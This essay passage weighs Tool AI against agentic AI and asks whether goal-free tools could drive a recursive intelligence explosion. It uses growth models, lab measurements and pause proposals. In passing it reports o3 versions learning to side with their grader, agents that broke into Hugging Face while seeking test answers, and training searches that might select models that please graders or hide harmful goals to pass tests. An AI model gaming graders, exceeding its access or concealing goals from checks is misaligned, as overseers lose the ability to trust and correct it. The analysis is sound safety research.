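Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. A model like o3 can also still run as a tool that reads a question and displays an answer. So the evidence supports training by reinforcement learning more strongly than it supports the claim that the finished system needs to act. This is only partly good news for safety, because versions of o3 learned to side with their grader even when they only answered questions.

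### A proof that agents can't do worse

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always choose just to give an answer. If T is the set of things a tool can do, A is the larger set of things an agent can do, and V is the value of the result, then

max V over A ≥ max V over T.

An agent does at least as well as a tool, and better when acting helps. Gwern says this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and operates long enough to make up for what it loses by trying things out. He adds that someone could accept the proof and still believe that the best tools and the best agents are equally intelligent.

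The inequality is correct, but it compares the best option in each set, and a real system has to find that option. Suppose giving advice is worth 10, and an agent could instead take any of 20 actions that are each worth 5. For each action, the agent has a one in ten chance of wrongly valuing it at 15. The chance that at least one action looks better than advice is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The agent therefore gets about 5.6 on average, while a tool that can only give advice always gets 10. With more data the agent would stop making these mistakes, which is why Gwern needs his first assumption.

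Such data can be expensive. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks just within a model's reach. One attempt may require the model to generate more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words). If the only feedback is whether the attempt succeeded, the model learns at most one bit from it, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Companies evidently still find this training worthwhile, but its inefficiency suggests that agents will take longest to become reliable at long tasks that nobody can check automatically or repeat cheaply.

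The proof also ignores the damage an agent can do by acting. Suppose a tool earns its owner $100 a day and an agent earns $120, but on one day in 1,000 the agent does $50,000 of damage. This costs $50 a day on average, so the agent is worth only $70 a day. An agent that foresaw the accident would hold back, as the proof requires, but accidents are usually unforeseen. Tools can also cause accidents when people follow bad advice, but someone at least has a chance to notice the mistake before acting on it. If the damage falls on strangers, the owner still compares $120 with $100 and buys the agent.

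### Ways to act without a general agent

Drexler agrees that people want things done, but he doesn't think this takes a single general agent. In his 2019 report, he claimed that such an agent would offer no compelling value over a collection of services that each focus on a task. A company that wants a new product could use one service to design it, another to test it and a third to order the parts, each with its own budget and deadline.

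Bostrom had already objected that a modern economy has too many tasks, and that they change too quickly, for anyone to write special software for each. Drexler answered that developing new services would itself be a service. Language models have made this answer more convincing, because the same model can translate, summarise or write code with only a change of prompt. But they have also made general agents easier to build than Drexler expected. He acknowledged this in 2023, and thought people would probably build such agents even though they had less to gain from doing so.

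Drexler and Gwern disagree less than it seems. A service that orders parts acts in the world, so in Gwern's terms it is an agent. Drexler drops the requirement that a person approve every step. He relies instead on limiting each system's task and on people making the important choices.

Bengio and colleagues also allow for action, by putting any agency the system needs into scaffold code that people can audit and having the Predictor check each output. This answers much of the economic argument, because the system could still book a customer's flight, and the check would take computing time rather than an hour of someone's time. It answers the argument from intelligence less well, because the Predictor would have to do without the kind of reinforcement learning that put o3 so far ahead of GPT-4o. Nobody has built a Predictor yet, so its performance can't be compared with that of agents.

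Bengio acknowledges that commercial pressure favors agents. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, recalls him saying in 2025 that companies were pouring resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck". Bengio called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible".

### How the forecasts turned out

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". In 2023, when millions of people were using ChatGPT, members of an online forum tried to work out who had been right.

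One participant thought both sides had been fairly wrong. AI had turned out more general than Karnofsky's side expected, with single systems useful for many things. But these systems were also extremely non-agentic, which surprised the participant, who would have expected so much generality to require agency. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, another credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was winning because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. A third, who expected agents, would admit to having been very wrong if, after five more years, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete and still couldn't carry out long series of actions without people.

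In September 2026, OpenAI launched personal assistants called Dots for customers who pay $100 a month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December it extended them to those who pay $20. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects, and they compete with Meta's Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct. They also act without waiting for instructions. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the assistant notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks whether the shop refunds the difference, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

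That approval step is the part of the system that still works like a tool. Ortiz (2026) mentions in *Dots opens up* that people also have to approve purchases they make through ChatGPT's Wallet feature. OpenAI has kept a person at steps where a mistake would be expensive and approval takes a few seconds, and has automated the watching and comparing that would take hours, which keeps h small in Amdahl's law.

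The launch shows that people want agents, but it doesn't yet show that selling them is profitable. OpenAI at first limited Dots to its more expensive plan because Dots need so much computing power, and it has since started sending some of their tasks to cheaper models. Forlini also cites a report that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, although only part of that can be due to agents.

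Mathematics is a harder test of Gwern's argument, because a proof is the kind of product a tool could deliver. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, in a 129-page paper that took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude translated the argument into Lean largely autonomously in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026) puts the number of agents in the dozens.

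Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a human effort to do the same since 2024. In *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, he congratulates Anthropic and explains that his project uses more modern methods, while Claude followed a 1995 account of the proof. So the agents had a detailed human text to work from.

A model that answers once and stops couldn't have done this, because something had to keep track of thousands of unfinished theorems, decide which to attempt next, and return to the ones that failed. In principle, an ordinary program could do that, like the loop in AlphaEvolve, which calls a language model for one small step at a time. Anthropic used agents, and nobody has published a comparison showing how much slower an ordinary program would be.

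Karnofsky's forecast that tools would be the default was roughly right for the first chatbots but is wrong for the leading products of late 2026. Gwern correctly predicted that companies would move toward agents. His stronger claim, that a tool can't match an agent's intelligence, remains open because companies have put little effort into building the best possible tool.

### Tools with agents inside

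A mathematician might enter a theorem on a website and later receive a proof. To her, the website is a perfect tool, because it returns text and lets her decide how to use it. But behind the page, dozens of agents may be running code, dividing up the work and sending each other messages.

This website meets only half of the definition of Tool AI. It leaves the use of its answer to people, but the systems that compute the answer pursue goals. This matters because the mathematician can't veto what the agents do while they work. People wanted only test answers from the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the harm came before anyone could review those answers.

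*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers use the word "agent", includes a five-step scale based on the AI's role when it works with a user. The lowest step is "AI as a tool", where a person fully controls the task and the AI takes over routine parts of it, and the highest is a fully autonomous agent. The proof website would rank near the top, since the mathematician controls only the question. But the scale doesn't record whether the agents can reach other people's computers, which matters more for safety. People get much of the protection they want from a tool if the agents run in a closed system with a fixed amount of computing power and can output only a proof that Lean will check.

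Conversely, a system can behave like an agent even if every calculation in it is a tool's. Gwern suggests that Google Maps may be a "secret agent". Google presumably tests different versions on its users all the time and keeps those that people use most. The process that selects the code then has the goal of increasing use, even though no line of the code does. Genewein and colleagues count any system that answers questions in a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text. On that view, a tool is an agent with few ways to affect the world, and people have to decide how many ways are too many.

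### What could hold the line

Gwern expected regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure to use them would always remain. Liability would reduce that pressure itself. In the earlier example, an owner who has to pay for the damage gets $70 a day from the agent and $100 from the tool, and so will choose the tool. But this works only if victims can trace the damage to the agent and the owner can afford to pay. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt the owner, the prospect of even greater damage gives the owner little more reason to choose the tool.

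*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the law of AI agents, argues that agents already pursue goals and respond to their circumstances, so the law could give the agents themselves incentives to behave well. This proposal assumes that companies will keep building agents, which the paper expects because capable agents are profitable.

Governments could also restrict agents directly. Genewein and colleagues mention licences, compulsory evaluations and incident reports, and think a large, visible accident could make further development politically or commercially impossible. They also warn that developers may move to countries with weaker rules, and that economic and military rivalry may override the rules. A licence based on the computing power used to train a model also would not distinguish a tool from an agent of the same size.

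Agreements between companies could run into a worse problem. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on a model's perplexity after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model that always had to choose between two equally likely continuations would have a perplexity of 2, and better models have lower values. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

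Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three drawbacks in this one. It doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Companies could also make the number look worse without making the model weaker. And if they can't improve prediction, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

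For Tool AI, such a cap would do almost the opposite of what is needed, because it would limit text prediction, the part of training that comes closest to building a tool, while leaving companies free to reward outcomes. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 for overall capability, against 149 for o3, so a cap could block GPT-4.5 and allow o3. A system like Scientist AI, which is supposed to get all its ability from accurate prediction, might be among the first to reach the limit, depending on how people measured prediction.

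Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still think the cap would do more good than harm, because it would gain time and companies could add further limits later. They share the worry about cheating, since a model that never writes the letter Z, for example, would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They also think today's models may already predict well enough for later training alone to produce an AI that surpasses human AI researchers.

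Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures would catch a dangerous agent that a perplexity limit misses, but they still wouldn't give companies a reason to prefer tools. To do that, an agreement would have to limit how much companies reward their models for the outcomes of long tasks, and also cover the scaffolds that turn finished models into agents.

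## How AI without goals could drive an intelligence explosion

Even if companies agreed to build only tools, AI might still improve faster and faster, because a tool could solve many of the problems in AI research. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. In a passage that the philosopher Toby Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine "could design even better machines", and people would soon be far behind.

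Good's argument depends on the machine's abilities, not its goals. Many later writers nevertheless pictured a single agent rewriting its own code to become more intelligent. If an intelligence explosion required such an agent, building AI without goals would prevent one.

### A loop in which no system has a goal

The argument that it doesn't need one has four steps:

1. Designing better AI involves many formally specified problems. Examples are making a training program run faster without changing its results, finding the training method that gives the fewest errors on a fixed set of texts, and raising the score on a set of programming tests.
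2. A strong solver finds good solutions to these problems.
3. People use the solutions to build the next AI system.
4. The next system is a stronger solver, so people give it the problems that the last one couldn't solve.

Suppose an engineer asks a solver for a faster version of a program that runs during AI training, and the new version cuts a training run from 100 days to 90. The company uses the ten days saved for more training, and the resulting model is slightly better at writing such programs. The solver doesn't need any information about its role in training its successor, and it would work the same way on a weather-forecasting program. No AI system in this loop needs goals of its own, because the company is the one pursuing better AI.

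The first step is the easiest to doubt, because "many" problems are not all of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing the training. Engineering problems often have an exact criterion, but it is harder to write one for choosing a promising research question. AI systems have improved quickly at reproducing the results of published papers, a task that falls between the two. On one benchmark, they succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved it fifteen months later. In this task, though, somebody has already chosen the question and found the answer.

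Drexler argued in 2019 that automating research step by step is the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Combining them all in one agent that transforms itself would be harder and bring no advantage. In his model, the collection of AI services improves as a whole.

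He also pointed out that a system can create a new ability without changing itself. One service can write the code for another, and testers can examine each version as a fixed piece of software. He thought people could keep control even if research moved fast. Basic research, such as the search for better algorithms, could run quickly with little guidance while people concentrated on the products that would act in the world.

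Drexler did not think this made the world safe. He expected self-modifying agents to become easier to build, since the same services would help anyone who still wanted one. In 2023 he added that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily in such a world, and perhaps unavoidably. He hoped that people would by then have equally advanced security services to contain them. But people would have to install those defences before the agents emerged, and a loop that improves AI attackers and defenders at the same speed doesn't guarantee that.

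### How fast the loop could go

Let A be some measure of AI capability. A common model has A grow at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^r,

where k sets the overall speed and r measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. The table starts with A at 1 and k at 1 a year.

| r | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.9 years | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
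| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

With r at 0.5, A = (1 + t/2)² after t years, and each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the one before. With r at 1, growth is exponential and all doublings take equally long. With r at 1.5, A = 1/(1 − t/2)², and each doubling takes only 71 per cent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Mathematicians call the point where A becomes infinite a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite literally. The equation must stop describing reality before that point, but it may fit well for much of the way there.

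The value of r comes out of a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With L researchers at work, technology A grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent β is above 0, because people find the easy ideas first. Now suppose that AI can do research as well as people, and let A stand for how efficiently it uses computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so L equals the number of chips, C, times A. Putting this into the equation gives

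dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

If C stays fixed, this is the first equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, that is, whenever the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3. Each doubling of A is then 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as fast as the one before. If the first takes six months, all the doublings together take just under four years. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last and no explosion follows. So the forecast depends on a fairly small difference between two numbers that researchers can measure only roughly. In the model, the researchers become more numerous but not cleverer, so Ord regards it as a lower bound on what might happen.

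The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better idea made the AI slightly better at once. In reality, someone has to build and train a new system first. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and shows that if it has a lower limit above zero, A can't become infinite in a finite period, however fast it grows. This is because only finitely many generations fit into that period, and each adds a finite amount.

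If r = 1.5, a new generation arrives every six months, and progress in between depends on the current generation, A is about 8.8 after two years, where the continuous equation gives infinity. It then reaches about 72 after three years and about 4,100 after four. Growth is still faster than any exponential, so people would find little comfort in the lack of a singularity.

A true singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers then let them make the next doubling in one year, the next in half a year, and so on, giving infinitely many doublings in four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed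 then multiplies by 16 every year.

Ord thinks a lower limit of this kind is very likely. Engineers can improve a scaffold in seconds, but developing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines may take decades. The fast loops affect only part of the system, so they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up for a while, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off.

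### What companies measured

AlphaEvolve is the clearest example of a tool improving its own successor. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made a program used to train its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened training by 1 per cent overall. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for a future Google AI chip. Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's programs, so all four steps of the loop are present. But the loop was weak, since at 1 per cent per generation, halving the training time would take 69 generations.

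By late 2026, companies were reporting much larger effects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far. Its researchers had about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and a loop of formally specified problems would improve performance on those tasks first.

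*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the increase in pace, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of it. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the headline figure.

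Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected such a large effect. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the usual name for the feedback loop.) Their surprise makes it less likely that wishful thinking shaped the analysis. But progress can speed up for other reasons, as the jump that Epoch AI found in 2024 shows.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI R&D work Claude does. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and separate copies of Claude rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported in September that, according to the company, Claude led 26 percent of the work, meaning that it did most of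 a task from a general instruction while people only supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the share had been under 1 percent in February, and Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

The exact figure may be inaccurate because an AI rated its own contribution. The tasks that Claude leads also can't account for METR's estimate on their own. If they used to take 26 per cent of the time and now took none, the whole process would be only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from work that people and Claude do together, which is possible because Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work.

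Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to a company report described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Perhaps something had changed, or perhaps he used the term more broadly. Some people count any use of AI to prepare training data for the next model as recursive self-improvement, and this can help a good deal without making progress faster than it was the year before.

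Most of this evidence supports the existence of the loop, but not the idea that tools could drive it. At Anthropic, the AI that leads a task is usually an agent that plans its work, runs experiments and corrects its mistakes. AlphaEvolve is much closer to a tool, and it contributed 1 per cent. Nobody has measured how far a company could get if its AI systems only solved formally specified problems and ordinary code or people did everything else.

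### Computing power and experiments

Faster researchers don't make experiments faster. To find out whether a new training method works, a company usually has to train a model with it, and the number of chips limits how many models it can train. If experiments take a third of the time and don't speed up at all, then by Amdahl's law researchers who work four times as fast will only double the pace of progress:

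1 ÷ (1/3 + (2/3)/4) = 2.

On those assumptions, even infinitely fast researchers would only triple it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says AI is very unlikely to be helping Anthropic already as much as a fourfold speedup of all its technical staff would.

Much of AI's growth also comes from outside the laboratory. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on chips grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together, these multiply effective computing by about 11 a year. If AI research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress alone, algorithms would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and effective computing would grow about 34 times (1.5 × 2.5 × 9). It would then grow as much in 12 months as it previously did in about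 17, which is a clear acceleration but far from an explosion.

The solver can ease this limit by writing faster training programs, finding smaller tests that predict the results of large ones, and stopping hopeless runs early. AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent improvement was of this kind. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. So a shortage of chips seems a good reason to doubt that progress will soon become a hundred times faster, but not that it could become several times faster.

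### Whether good problems come only from the real world

Another objection is that even if AI automates AI research, the result would not be good at much else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that getting good at solving problems requires a supply of them, and that for most tasks only slow contact with the real world provides one. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Automated AI researchers in a data centre would keep raising their test scores, and might think they were approaching superintelligence while their abilities outside the tests hardly changed.

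Reed's first reason is that AI systems seem to become good at whatever they practise. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning in specially built environments. One company that supplies them says an engineer spends a week on each, to fix a single weakness in a leading model. Reed thinks that if general ability grew by itself, companies wouldn't have to buy a separate environment to fix each weakness.

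His second reason is that the data for practising most tasks doesn't exist. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but most other people leave only descriptions of what they did. A model can read a lot of advice about negotiation without seeing which of its own offers the other side would have accepted. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His own test is the board game Dominion, which Claude plays rather badly even though it writes convincing advice about it.

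People usually reply that a more intelligent system would learn from less data, or would simulate what it needs. Reed answers that learning efficiently from data doesn't help when there isn't any. Simulating a market would require knowing what millions of buyers want, and some of those preferences don't exist until a seller makes an offer and the buyers choose. Even for code, artificial tests can mislead. Reed cites a finding that maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted on a well-known benchmark.

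This is the problem of the flawed verifier, applied to the whole loop. The four steps need a criterion for "better AI", and people can specify a benchmark score much more exactly than good judgement in running a hospital. The stronger the solver becomes, the better it will be at finding training methods that raise the score without improving anything else. Ord makes a similar point about the mathematics, which is that the computing efficiency of AI could rise sharply while performance did not improve in any field where no program can rate the answers.

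Reed's argument is strongest against the claim that research in a sealed data centre would produce superintelligence in every field within months. He admits that the argument is partly a guess, and he still expects the world to look very different in 50 years. One weakness is that leading AI systems aren't sealed off. Companies already sell agents that work for huge numbers of people and can learn from the results if customers share them. Another is that some dangerous abilities need little practice in the outside world. Reed treats programming as the great exception to his argument, and much the same is true of mathematics. An explosion limited to those two fields would still produce systems that are extremely good at breaking ciphers, hacking into computers and designing AI.

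The objection also raises a concern about Tool AI. A loop of tools could run fastest in fields with exact criteria, such as code and mathematics. AI that is brilliant in those fields but mediocre at judging people and institutions isn't obviously safer than AI whose abilities all grow together.

### Whether people can stop the loop

In the third of the four steps, people install the result. If no system in the loop has the goal of improving, none will resist if people decide not to install it. This is an advantage over an agent that aims to become more capable. An engineer can leave a faster program uninstalled for a year while colleagues study it, and the solver that wrote it won't look for another way to get it installed.

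How much checking slows the loop depends on how long each generation takes. If a generation takes six months, a week of review slows the loop by about 4 per cent. If it takes a day, the same review means each generation takes eight days instead of one, and a company that skips it will be far ahead of one that doesn't. So the faster the loop runs, the more pressure companies face to let a program install each new version.

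Large companies already leave most routine checking to software. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to a person. These figures cover what agents do on the company's computers, not who approves changes to the next model, but they show how little of the activity people could review themselves.

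People may also recognise the moment to stop only after it has passed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that, contrary to Anthropic's conclusion, those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Wanting to slow down also doesn't seem to be enough. In September, while METR was still collecting its data, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei publicly called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR then found that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated, which suggests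 that it doesn't expect to stop alone.

Pausing the loop would require more people to agree over time, as running it becomes cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a research run that costs $10 million today would cost about $10,000 in five years and $10 in ten. A handful of companies can perhaps agree to pause the loop while only they can afford it, but it would be much harder to get everyone to agree once a run costs $10.

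Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. A regulator would then see generations getting shorter before the effects appeared in products. The figures would be useful whether the systems in the loop are tools or agents, because an agent also needs time to build its successor. But he warns that measurements over a short period can't establish whether an explosion is under way, since growth may speed up or slow down later.

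### What could go wrong without goals

Ord lists several reasons why fast self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. One is that a single AI with bad goals could corrupt all its successors, which couldn't happen if no system had goals. The other reasons would still apply. AI would gain abilities faster than safety researchers, companies and governments could respond. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. And a developer a few months ahead of its rivals might end up with an overwhelming lead.

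Even without a singularity, if AI research ran at ten times its present speed, a year would bring a decade's worth of new abilities. For example, suppose an honest tool discovers how to break a widely used cipher, and the world takes five years to replace that cipher. If criminals would have needed another eight years to find the same attack at the old speed, the replacement comes in time. At ten times the speed, they need less than ten months, but the replacement still takes five years because faster research doesn't speed up the work of updating millions of machines.

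Who owns the system matters more with a tool than with an agent, because a tool works for whoever controls it, while an agent with its own goals might turn against its owners. If a feedback loop gives one company or government a large lead in weapons design or hacking, the software's lack of goals won't restrain the people who use it.

The loop may also stop being free of goals, because it selects for better scores and nothing in that criterion excludes systems that pursue outcomes. If the tests include long tasks, a training method that produces a persistent agent may score higher than one that produces a passive solver, and a search through training methods will return it. A search might also favour methods that teach models to please their grader, since this raises scores on almost every test. The solver that proposes such a method need not have goals of its own. Drexler's remark that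 agents would be products of the research process, not parts of it, expresses his hope, but it also describes this danger.

Developers could add a test for hidden goals to the criterion, but the search would then also select for systems that have such goals and pass the test. Suppose each new generation has a 2 per cent chance of acquiring a harmful goal unnoticed and passing it on. The chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, over ten generations and about 64 per cent over 50. People would have 25 years to improve their tests before the fiftieth generation if a new one arrived every six months, but less than a year if one arrived every week.
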